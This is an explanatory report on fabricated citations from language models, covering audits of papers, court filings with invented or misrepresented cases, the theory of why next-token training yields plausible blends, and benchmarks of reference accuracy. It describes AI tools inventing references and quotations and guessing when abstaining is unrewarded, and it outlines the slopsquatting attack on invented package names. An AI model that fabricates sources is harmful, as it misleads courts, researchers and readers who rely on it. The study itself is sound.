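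The increase in fabricated citations is better established than their overall frequency. Both audits found the sharpest rise from mid-2024, and smaller audits that confirmed each fabrication individually also found an increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found 20 affected papers (0.28%) at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 275 (2.59%) in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated. At the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

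Most affected papers contain only a few fabrications. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors accept a model's mixture of real and false references without checking every one. This would also explain why rates in published papers are far below those in controlled tests of models, where no author has removed any false references.

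Later checks catch few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When they compared bioRxiv preprints with their journal versions, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

Fabricated references also skew towards well-known researchers. They were 22.2% less likely than real ones to name anyone with a publication record, but the real researchers they did name had 68.8% more publications than those in comparable genuine citations. This fits the finding in *GhostCite* that models repeatedly return famous papers.

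### How an estimate fell from 17.0% to 0.14%

An auditor's program can also make a real reference look false. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, an information systems researcher at Bakırçay University in Turkey, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent surveys of language model research led to no digital object. After a reader asked how this figure related to the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the data and withdrew the result. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains what went wrong.

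The first version read the references from PDF files, and extracting text from a PDF often loses the spaces. A DOI could run into the word "URL" after it, as in 10.1145/3544548.3581340.URL. The program looked up the whole string, found nothing and recorded the identifier as invented. Of the 154 citations it labelled as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and another 33 had lost their endings. The program also found no citations in 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained a third of all the references.

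For the second version, İlter read the bibliographies from the LaTeX source, the files authors use to typeset their papers. This gave 9,281 references, including 9,012 scholarly works that could be checked. A program looked up each DOI and arXiv number, compared the registered title with the cited one, and searched Crossref and OpenAlex if neither identifier confirmed the reference. It recorded failed searches separately from searches that found nothing.

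The program left 326 references for İlter to judge with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At least 208 were real works, and 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar documents. Thirteen were fabricated, or 0.14% of the 9,012. Nine of the 13 were chimeric, and İlter could not trace the other four to any publication.

İlter then checked the 939 items that the first version had flagged as phantom references. The new program automatically verified 652 of them as real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the source files and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the 939 was among the 13 fabrications.

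The new figure is much more trustworthy, but less precise than it appears. İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, using a formula that wrongly treats references as independent. One survey contained seven of the fabrications and another contained four, so a different set of 50 surveys could easily have a rate outside that range. No second person checked the verdicts, and most were based on the record the program had found and on bibliographic knowledge, without a new search.

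İlter's finding that the fabrications are concentrated in a few papers is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that they are widely spread. Even in the two worst surveys, only about 2% of the references were fabricated. The re-audit also shows why Zhao and colleagues needed a baseline, since they too had to extract references from PDFs for the 39% of arXiv papers without LaTeX source. Subtracting the earlier rate corrects for extraction errors only if they did not become more common.

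### Chimeric references field by field

One of the surveys cites a paper by Patrick Schramowski, a researcher who studies moral biases in language models. Almost every field has changed:

| Field | As cited | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" | "Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases …" |
| First author | Schramowski | Schramowski |
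| Second author | Ceyda Turan | Cigdem Turan |
| Third author | Nora Andersen | Nico Andersen |
| Other authors | None | Rothkopf, Kersting |
| Journal | *Patterns* | *Nature Machine Intelligence* |
| Year | 2022 | 2022 |
| DOI | In the form *Patterns* uses | A *Nature Machine Intelligence* DOI |

The subject, the lead author and the year are right. Two other authors have the right surnames and initials but the wrong first names. *Patterns* is a real journal, and the false DOI begins with the correct prefix for the journal's publisher. A reader who knows the field would recognise Schramowski's work and have little reason to check the citation.

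The errors in the entry for Self-Refine, a method in which a model improves its own answers, are harder to detect. The entry has the correct arXiv number for the 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, but the authors are invented and the title ends with an extra "with GPT-4". A program that checks whether the number exists on arXiv will find a valid record, even though that record has different authors and a different title. If the program also compares titles, it may treat the added words as a minor variation.

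İlter also compared the authors in the results of a title search, but this flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. Five had titles so altered that the search no longer led to the real work, and two passed as variant titles of a real paper. Comparing the authors with the arXiv record would have exposed the difference for the two entries with correct arXiv numbers.

İlter found 41 citations of real works with faulty identifiers, an error three times as common as fabrication. In 30 of the 41, the identifier belonged to a different work.

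### Invented cases and invented quotations in court

Lawyers in England and the United States cite earlier decisions to support their arguments. Filings written with AI have cited decisions that do not exist and real decisions that do not support the lawyer's point.

In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled on a boy's challenge to his prosecution for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. In its written reasons for continuing the prosecution, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal decision, with a reference number in the usual form. The court wrote in its judgment that "this decision does not exist" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

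The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision of 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the legal propositions she had drawn from *R v J* either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but rejected the challenge because the test was whether the principles were wrong in law, and they found that the ones the lawyers criticised were not. If the boy's lawyers were right about *R v JTB*, replacing the invented case with the real one would have produced a citation to an existing case that did not contain the propositions attributed to it.

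Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes an earlier error in an extradition case, where the CPS cited two invented authorities in its grounds of opposition. A barrister then repeated both in the next document. Lawyers on both sides noticed them before the hearing, so they did not affect the ruling.

False quotations from real cases are harder to catch than invented cases, because the citation leads to a genuine decision. A clear example is *Leiske v. Kidd*, in the Delaware Court of Chancery. In January 2026 the defendants pointed out invented citations and quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that a generative AI tool had revised the text and that he had not verified the citations. He also filed a corrected brief.

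In her July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) found that the correction "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis." The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people in positions of trust almost always have financial interests aligned with those of the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision about using company money for personal benefit, but it does not state that principle.

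By removing the quotation marks, the lawyer stopped claiming that the court had written those words, but he still claimed that it had adopted the idea. Any wording would do for that claim, provided it was true. He had corrected the sentence as though the wording were the only problem. The court later fined him $2,500 and did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

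The same court had seen a similar misuse a year earlier. An order by the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) describes a motion that cited a real case, *Terramar*, to support the court's broad discretion over disputes about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. *Terramar* had nothing to do with discovery. In 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled that all five lawyers for a patent company had broken the rules by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities.

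Counts of such cases depend on what the counter includes. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three in the United Kingdom in February 2025. He had 100 entries by 28 October 2026, and *R v J* brought the total to 101 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His list includes suspected and disputed errors, and an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. He provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people or companies without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

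The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). This search covers a smaller area and a shorter period than the other search, but a wider range of material, including witness statements written with AI. Both searches miss most errors in the lower courts, which often do not publish their decisions.

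### False identifiers that acquire a record

A fabricated reference can start to look real once a published paper cites it. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it has no copy of them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that led to no real publication. An author who searches for a false title may therefore find it listed, and another paper that cites it makes it look more real.

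Someone can deliberately make an invented software package name real by publishing a package under it. Programmers install shared code by package name, and an installer downloads whatever a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, holds under that name. Models sometimes write code that requires a plausibly named package that nobody has published. Usually the installation fails and the programmer notices.

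But anyone can publish a package under an unclaimed name. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the package names it invents and register one of them with malicious code inside. A programmer who later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. The risk depends partly on how often a model invents the same name, since a name that appears only once is of little use to an attacker. Once the attacker has registered the name, checking that the package exists gives no protection, just as a valid arXiv number did not expose the false Self-Refine entry.

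### Tracing an error to its cause

Across many papers, the evidence is strong that language models caused most of the increase. Unmatched references were stable before ChatGPT and rose sharply afterwards. Zhao and colleagues estimated language model use from the wording of arXiv abstracts, and found more fabricated references in fields and papers that showed more signs of use. The correlation across fields was 0.44, so other causes may also contribute. In an extract from the *Lancet* letter in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, Topaz and colleagues also name deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research.

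The cause of a single false reference is much harder to establish. In the worst survey İlter examined, two entries list the same two invented co-authors, and another credits a paper to "The AI Guy". The second-worst survey attributes research systems to generic pairs such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa". A human author making independent mistakes would be unlikely to produce these patterns, but İlter does not treat them as proof that a model produced them.

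Some errors that look like a model's work probably have a more ordinary cause. One survey attributes a *Nature* article to "Jo, A." instead of its two authors. The article's illustrator is Pawel Jońca, and İlter suspects that a program collecting bibliographic data took the name from the picture credit. Zhao and colleagues' baseline is meant to account for such errors across a whole collection, but it cannot identify individual ones.

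Courts can demand an explanation for a false citation or quotation but do not always get a reliable one. The judgment on *R v J* does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) traces the explanation to the Guardian, which understood that the nonexistent case came from an AI summary in an internet search, and to a CPS statement that blamed internet research. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes an American government lawyer who told a court that false quotations came from a draft he had filed by mistake. Justice Department investigators found that the quotations came from an AI platform and that he had misled the court.

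*Leiske v. Kidd* is unusual because the tool is known. According to Brinsa, the lawyer used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product, to help draft and condense arguments. Knowing the tool does not establish how the false statement about *Perconti* arose. The model may have misstated the case based on its training, or it may have altered an accurate passage in its input while shortening the brief.

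## Why training on next-word prediction produces plausible blends

A single false citation rarely reveals its cause, but the way developers train language models helps to explain why blends are common. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the training program calculates the *loss*

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining lowers this loss across the whole training collection. With natural logarithms, a token the model was certain of adds nothing to the sum, a token with a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69, and a token with a probability of 1/10 adds 2.30.

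The training loss counts every token equally and doesn't check whether a complete reference is right. Suppose a model is sure of every character of a DOI except the last digit, where it gives all ten digits the same probability. Learning that digit would make the DOI correct and lower the summed loss by 2.30. Raising the probability of each of 13 ordinary words from 50% to 60% would lower the loss slightly more, without correcting the DOI.

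Plausible blends arise mostly because a model can predict text well without having learned which details go together. Predicting one token at a time is not itself the problem. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that the token losses add up to the loss for the whole document, so a perfect next-token predictor would also give whole references their correct probabilities. They allow that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has limited computation and so may start a sentence it cannot finish truthfully, but most blends can be explained without this limit.

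### A toy example with 81 references

Here are three invented papers about salt marshes:

| Author | Title | Journal | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | "Tides in Shallow Bays" | *Coastal Letters* | 2011 |
| Birch | "Sediment after Storms" | *Marine Survey* | 2014 |
| Cedar | "Mapping Salt Marshes" | *Estuary Review* | 2018 |

Suppose a model has learned which authors, titles, journals and years suit this topic, but not which belong together. It picks one of three options in each of four fields, so it can write 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 references, all equally probable. Only three of these exist, and 24 of the other 78 have just one field wrong. One of the 24 gives Alder's paper the right title and year but places it in *Marine Survey*.

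If each field has 1,000 options across all topics, the total loss on a real reference from this list falls as follows:

| What the model has learned | Loss per reference | Share of its references that exist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6 | 3 in a trillion |
| Which options suit the topic | 4.4 | 3.7% |
| Which options belong together | 1.1 | 100% |

The model achieves 88% of the possible reduction in loss by learning only what suits the topic, but 96% of its references are still false. Real models also learn some of the links between fields. If the model in this example picked an author and then matched each remaining field to that author 90% of the time, 73% of its references would exist.

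For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT gave the right university but the wrong year, 2002, and the wrong title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles would suit a researcher in Kalai's field. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, a single chatbot gave three different wrong titles, as one would expect if its probability was spread over several candidates.

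Trigram models, common in the 1980s, cannot link the fields of a reference because they predict each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model must be wrong at least half the time if the two openings are equally common. Modern models can use the whole text so far, but that helps with a reference only if they have learned which author wrote which paper.

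### The pull of common strings

Even when a task has only one right answer, a model may prefer a more common string. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derive this prediction from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is the *prior*, which measures how common the output is in general. The factor before it is the *likelihood*, which measures how well the output accounts for the input. In a deterministic task, such as decoding a simple cipher, only one output fits the input, so a perfect likelihood would be zero for every other output and the prior would make no difference. But a model learns the likelihood imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible and the prior helps determine which one the model produces.

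Suppose the likelihood favours a rare correct string over a common wrong one by 20 to 1, but the common string is 100 times as frequent in ordinary text. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong string. If the model had learned the task better and the likelihood favoured the correct string by 1,000 to 1, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of the correct one. Manuscript editors use the same arithmetic to recover a rare word that a scribe has replaced with a common one, and a model makes the same mistake as the scribe when its likelihood favours the correct string too weakly.

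When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it changed the unusual name to "Annabeth", as the theory predicts. It also changed "Copyright" to "Prophetic", which is hardly a more natural word before "Users", so the prior does not explain every error. Across many sentences, the predicted effect was large. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of likely sentences and 13% of unlikely ones. It chose the most probable token at each step, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

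McCoy and colleagues claim that rare strings are harder for models, but not impossible. They do not claim that models actually calculate a prior and a likelihood. They leave out post-training, arguing that pretraining lasts much longer and probably matters more. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) defend reasoning from the training objective because developers specify the objective and so understand it better than they understand the resulting model. The objective is therefore a good source of predictions, but experiments are still needed to measure how strong the effect is in a particular model.

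### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that certain pretrained models must state falsehoods at or above a minimum rate. Their proof starts from an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample occur exactly once, about a fifth of the facts in further text from the same source will be new.

The proof also relies on *calibration*, meaning that a model's probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated language model should therefore assign about a fifth of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data. The model has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods.

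In the simplest version of the result, with probability at least 1 − δ,

H ≥ M − C − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here H is the rate of false statements, M is the share of facts that appear once in the training data, C is the model's miscalibration, and n is the number of training documents. The quantity s describes how heavily falsehoods outnumber facts, with at most e^(−s) facts for each falsehood.

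The assumptions are strict. The documents are independent samples from a source that never changes, and each contains at most one fact and no falsehoods. The model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, so no rule predicts an unseen one, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that relax the last condition. They expect most real conditions to make matters worse, but acknowledge that some, such as having several facts in a document, might reduce the minimum.

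*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the 1977 publication date of *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact, one that no rule could supply. Many identifiers are partly arbitrary. The DOI of Watson and Crick's paper can be worked out from its volume and page numbers, but no rule derives those numbers from its title.

The 2023 formula works poorly for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term is 0.82 at 99% confidence, and subtracting it from M leaves little or nothing. Kalai and colleagues fixed this in 2025 with a theorem that also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear once among a billion training examples, their theorem implies that a calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 19%.

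Kalai and Vempala doubt that models fabricate references because the facts appear only once in the training data. Authors, universities and indexes all publicise papers, so most references appear several times. They suggest that models may instead lack the capacity to store all these references alongside everything else. Repetition is plausible for titles and authors, but an obscure paper's page range or DOI might still appear next to its title only once, especially after developers remove duplicate pages. The near-total failure in *GhostCite* on references dated 2025 probably has a further cause, since many of those papers would have come out after the models' training data was collected. The assumption of an unchanging source excludes this case.

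A broader result from Kalai and colleagues applies however often a fact appears. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The test accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. If V is the number of true statements and m is the share that the test gets wrong, then

error rate when writing ≥ 2m − V/E − miscalibration

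In the toy example, the model gives each of the 81 references a probability of 1/81, which is below the cut-off of 1/78. The test therefore rejects them all, including the real ones, which make up half of the test cases, so its error rate is 1/2. This puts the model's minimum error rate at 2 × 1/2 − 3/78, or 96.2%, and its actual error rate is 96.3%. A model whose probabilities do not separate real references from blends will write blends, whether because of rare data, limited capacity or something else.

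Both results depend on calibration, which pretraining encourages. If a model's probabilities for a group of statements were too high overall, scaling them down would reduce the loss. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes reducing false statements by deliberately miscalibrating a model. Making it overconfident in facts it has learned well leaves less probability for unseen ones.

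### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it does not know a reference, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining unless p is zero.

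They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table gives the average score for a guess, while abstaining always scores zero:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.75 (lose 3 points) | t = 0.9 (lose 9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
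| 4% | 0.04 | −2.84 | −8.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) The top row roughly matches the toy model, which has a 3.7% chance of writing a real reference. Without a penalty, the model should still write a reference.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. This doesn't show how far developers train models to do well on those benchmarks. But rewards used in training can have the same flaw. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the standard reward for short factual questions also gives no credit for expressing uncertainty, and a small model that had rarely abstained began to do so often once its reward gave credit for it.

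### How errors accumulate

Longer strings are also harder to reproduce exactly. By the earlier formula, a model with an error rate of 0.1% per token would reproduce about 82% of 200-token passages perfectly, compared with 37% of 1,000-token passages. To get 99% of the longer passages right, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 tokens.

Arbuzov (2025) argues in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that this calculation is too pessimistic for most writing. He says that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If only 100 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carried the 0.1% risk of error, the answer would be right about 90% of the time. His argument is a good one for explanations, where a model can replace most words with others. But in an exact span, any wrong token makes the span wrong, although some tokens are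 still easier to predict than others.

Arbuzov also notes that errors tend to differ between attempts, so a majority vote can remove them. Voting would help with scattered copying errors, but it would help less with references if a model keeps citing the same famous paper.

Measured error rates often rise with length, so the simple formula tends to overestimate accuracy. In *LongProc* (2025), a set of tests that require long structured outputs, most models did worse than a constant error rate would predict, though Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the prediction on two tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) used repetitive tasks with a single right answer and found that the error rate per step grew as the output got longer, until accuracy fell sharply. Neither paper gives an error rate for DOIs or quotations, but both are evidence against assuming that a model's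 accuracy on short strings carries over to long ones.

Errors are especially hard to repair in strings with little redundancy. Ordinary prose is redundant because each part makes the others easier to guess. Someone who reads "It has not escaped our notce" knows which letter is missing, and a model that has written it can still continue the sentence correctly. The digits of a random key can't be guessed from one another, so the digits after a mistake don't reveal it. A reference is worse in one respect, because a model that has written the wrong volume may then choose a page and year that match it.

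Some identifiers include deliberate redundancy. The last digit of an ISBN, the number that identifies a book, is calculated from the others, so a program can detect any single wrong digit. The rules for DOIs don't require such a digit. Even with an ISBN, a person or program has to do the calculation, and it shows only that there is an error, like the Masoretes' verse counts.

### What a model can copy in principle

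A model need not make mistakes when the source is in its input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, because a system could check its output against the source. Accuracy then depends on whether the network can locate its position in the source and has enough memory.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings. The transformer searches the input for the last n tokens it wrote, then writes the token that follows them there. For a vocabulary of D tokens, a transformer whose width grows in proportion to n log D can copy strings of up to D^n tokens. Its error rate is lower than the chance that some run of n tokens occurs twice in the string.

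For a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D, that chance is less than L²/D^n for runs of n tokens. With 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26, the limit is about 20% for runs of four letters and 0.8% for runs of five. Random strings are therefore easy to copy by this method, though hard to repair. Wen and colleagues conjecture that frontier models use a similar method, which would explain their trouble with repetitive text.

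State space models, a newer design, save computing power by compressing everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. Jelassi and colleagues proved that such a model cannot reliably copy a random string that needs more bits than its memory holds. A string of 300 random letters needs about 1,410 bits, so a model with 1,400 bits of memory would get more than 99.9% of such strings wrong. Practical models have far more memory than that. Jelassi and colleagues calculated that a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The limit therefore matters mainly for long inputs.

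The theorem on fixed memory sets a limit that applies however well developers train the model. The theorem on transformers is weaker. It shows that weights capable of exact copying exist, but not that training will find them or that a model will copy exactly whenever a user needs it to.

### Where the theory stops

Kalai and colleagues explicitly say that fabrication is avoidable in systems other than calibrated base models, which have had only pretraining, although the titles of these papers can suggest otherwise. They describe a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system makes no false statements, and their theorem does not apply to it because it is not a calibrated predictor of ordinary text.

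Looking things up avoids much of the difficulty too. Kalai and Vempala note that consulting a database of facts could help even if someone built it entirely from the model's own training data, since the database would not have to fit its records into the weights. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts the general point in terms of information. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

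R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y, and I(X;Y) is the amount of that uncertainty that the input X removes. For factual questions, retrieval can supply the missing information and raise the ceiling to 1. For a poem, no document can settle what the right output is.

Majumdar's ceiling fits obscure references better than famous ones. The ceiling depends on what the input contains, but a model may reproduce the DOI of Watson and Crick's paper from its weights even though the question doesn't include it. His division of tasks is still useful, because a citation in a stated style has a right answer that someone can look up.

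Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is still the best policy if a search finds nothing and the scoring gives no credit for abstaining. The system must also recognise when to search. Kalai and Vempala compare inventing a book title with writing an inequality that nobody has written before, such as 17 < 124398. People know they may make up a true inequality but not a title. Kalai and Vempala think models may be able to represent the same distinction, but next-token loss does not require them to act on it.

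## Experiments on references and quotations recalled from memory

If a model has learned which details suit a topic but not which ones belong together, it should write references in which each field looks right but the whole describes no real paper. Researchers test this by turning off web search, asking a model for references and looking up each one in bibliographic databases.

The best-known early figures come from a 2023 study by William Walters and Esther Wilder, described in Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, often with real authors' names on invented titles. Both models are now long out of date.

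Tests from 2026 cover many more models. In *GhostCite*, 13 models wrote references for 40 fields of computer science. Naser tested ten models in four subjects, and none of them gave formal references unless the prompt asked for them. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 references from nine open models. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, had models fill gaps in medical papers. The rates differ partly because each team counted something different:

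| Test | Models | What counted as false | Share false, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | 13, released December 2024 to September 2025 | No closely matching title | 14.2% to 94.9% |
| Naser | 10, of which six are their makers' smaller models | Poor match on title, authors and year combined | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26, released March 2023 to May 2026 | No matching title | 10.2% to 98.4% |
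| Chen and colleagues | 9, with 8 to 32 billion parameters | Any field wrong | 89.5% to 99.6% |

Chen and colleagues' figures are the worst because they count a reference as false if even one field is wrong, and because their models are small. Naser's figures are probably slightly too high, since eight of 75 references that his program had rejected turned out to be real on a second check.

### Which fields fail

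Chen and colleagues asked for 5, 10 or 15 computer science references at a time, in eight citation styles. They checked each field against OpenAlex and used another model with web search for doubtful cases. Two experts who reviewed 200 of the verdicts agreed with 93% of them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most accurate of the nine models, got these shares right:

| Field | 5 references | 10 references | 15 references |
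|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16.0% | 13.6% | 13.1% |
| Journal or conference | 39.8% | 39.3% | 38.6% |
| Year | 43.0% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Title | 45.8% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| DOI | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Whole reference | 10.5% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

Authors were the least accurate field for every model at every list length.

The DOI figures are harder to interpret. In lists of 15 references, the model got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, so at least 13% of its references had a correct DOI and a wrong title. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model had learned unusually many identifiers. Their program, which looks up the DOI first, may also have accepted some DOIs that belong to other papers, as in the false Self-Refine entry. This can easily happen in computer science, where many DOIs contain an arXiv number. arXiv numbers its papers in sequence each month, so an invented number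 often belongs to a real paper.

Citation style made no measurable difference to error rates. For every field, any two styles were within four percentage points of each other. This makes sense if the errors come from recall, because a style mostly changes the order, punctuation and abbreviation of the fields.

Accuracy fell as the lists grew longer. The drop was slight for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but steep for some other models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base got 57.1% of titles right in lists of five and 32.5% in lists of 15. Across all the models, the first two references in a list were the most accurate. Accuracy dropped sharply at the third and then levelled off, so models apparently start with the papers they can reproduce best. *GhostCite* found no consistent effect of list length, but its lists had 10, 20 or 30 references, so the first two never made up more than a fifth of a list.

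Instruction training barely changed the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which does not support Haque and colleagues' suggestion that post-training weakens exact reproduction. Training on another model's reasoning may lower accuracy more. In lists of 15 references, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 got 0.4% of references entirely right, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version.

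### Finding a paper and naming its authors

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and removed one reference from each. They asked the models to supply the missing reference in full, with a DOI or PubMed number. Any real paper counted, even if it was not the one they had removed and did not support the passage. They sorted 24,518 responses into four groups:

| Group | Meaning | Share of all responses |
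|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper, and an identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refuses to supply a reference | 1.7% |

As a share of all responses, including those in which the model declined, fabrications ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Together, the five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of the time.

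The passages were difficult because in 50 of the 69, the removed reference was itself a known fabrication, so a real paper that fitted the passage may not have existed. At least in this test, the models mostly made up new false references instead of repeating the printed ones. Their titles had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the printed titles, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched.

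Some models could find real papers but not name their authors:

| Model | Verifiable references | Verifiable references with correct authors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.9%, although it found real papers almost as often as Opus 4.6.

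Across all verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1%, the year in 95.8% and the author list in 51.7%. The percentages for journals and years are much higher than in Chen and colleagues' test because they exclude references to papers that do not exist. Most of the faulty author lists began with the correct first author and continued with invented coauthors.

Author lists are difficult partly because every name has to be right. A model that gets each name right 90% of the time will get a list of six right only 53% of the time. Coauthors are probably also harder to learn than first authors, since a paper that mentions another in passing often names only the first author and adds "et al."

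Topaz and colleagues accepted author lists that the model had shortened with "et al.", so a model that named fewer authors had fewer opportunities for error. Some of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could come from how many authors each model named.

Identifiers can also be wrong when the rest of a reference is right. One model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Chen and colleagues also found signs inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that errors in different fields of a reference arise separately.

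### Four recurring errors

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, read through false and doubtful references from four older models: Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They describe four recurring errors:

| Their name for it | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Venue laundering | A real journal or conference, with a title it never published |
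| Author bricolage | Plausible surnames from the field, in a combination that no paper has |
| Identifier fabrication and omission | A DOI that has the right form but is invalid, or no DOI at all |
| Title drift | A close paraphrase of a real paper's title |

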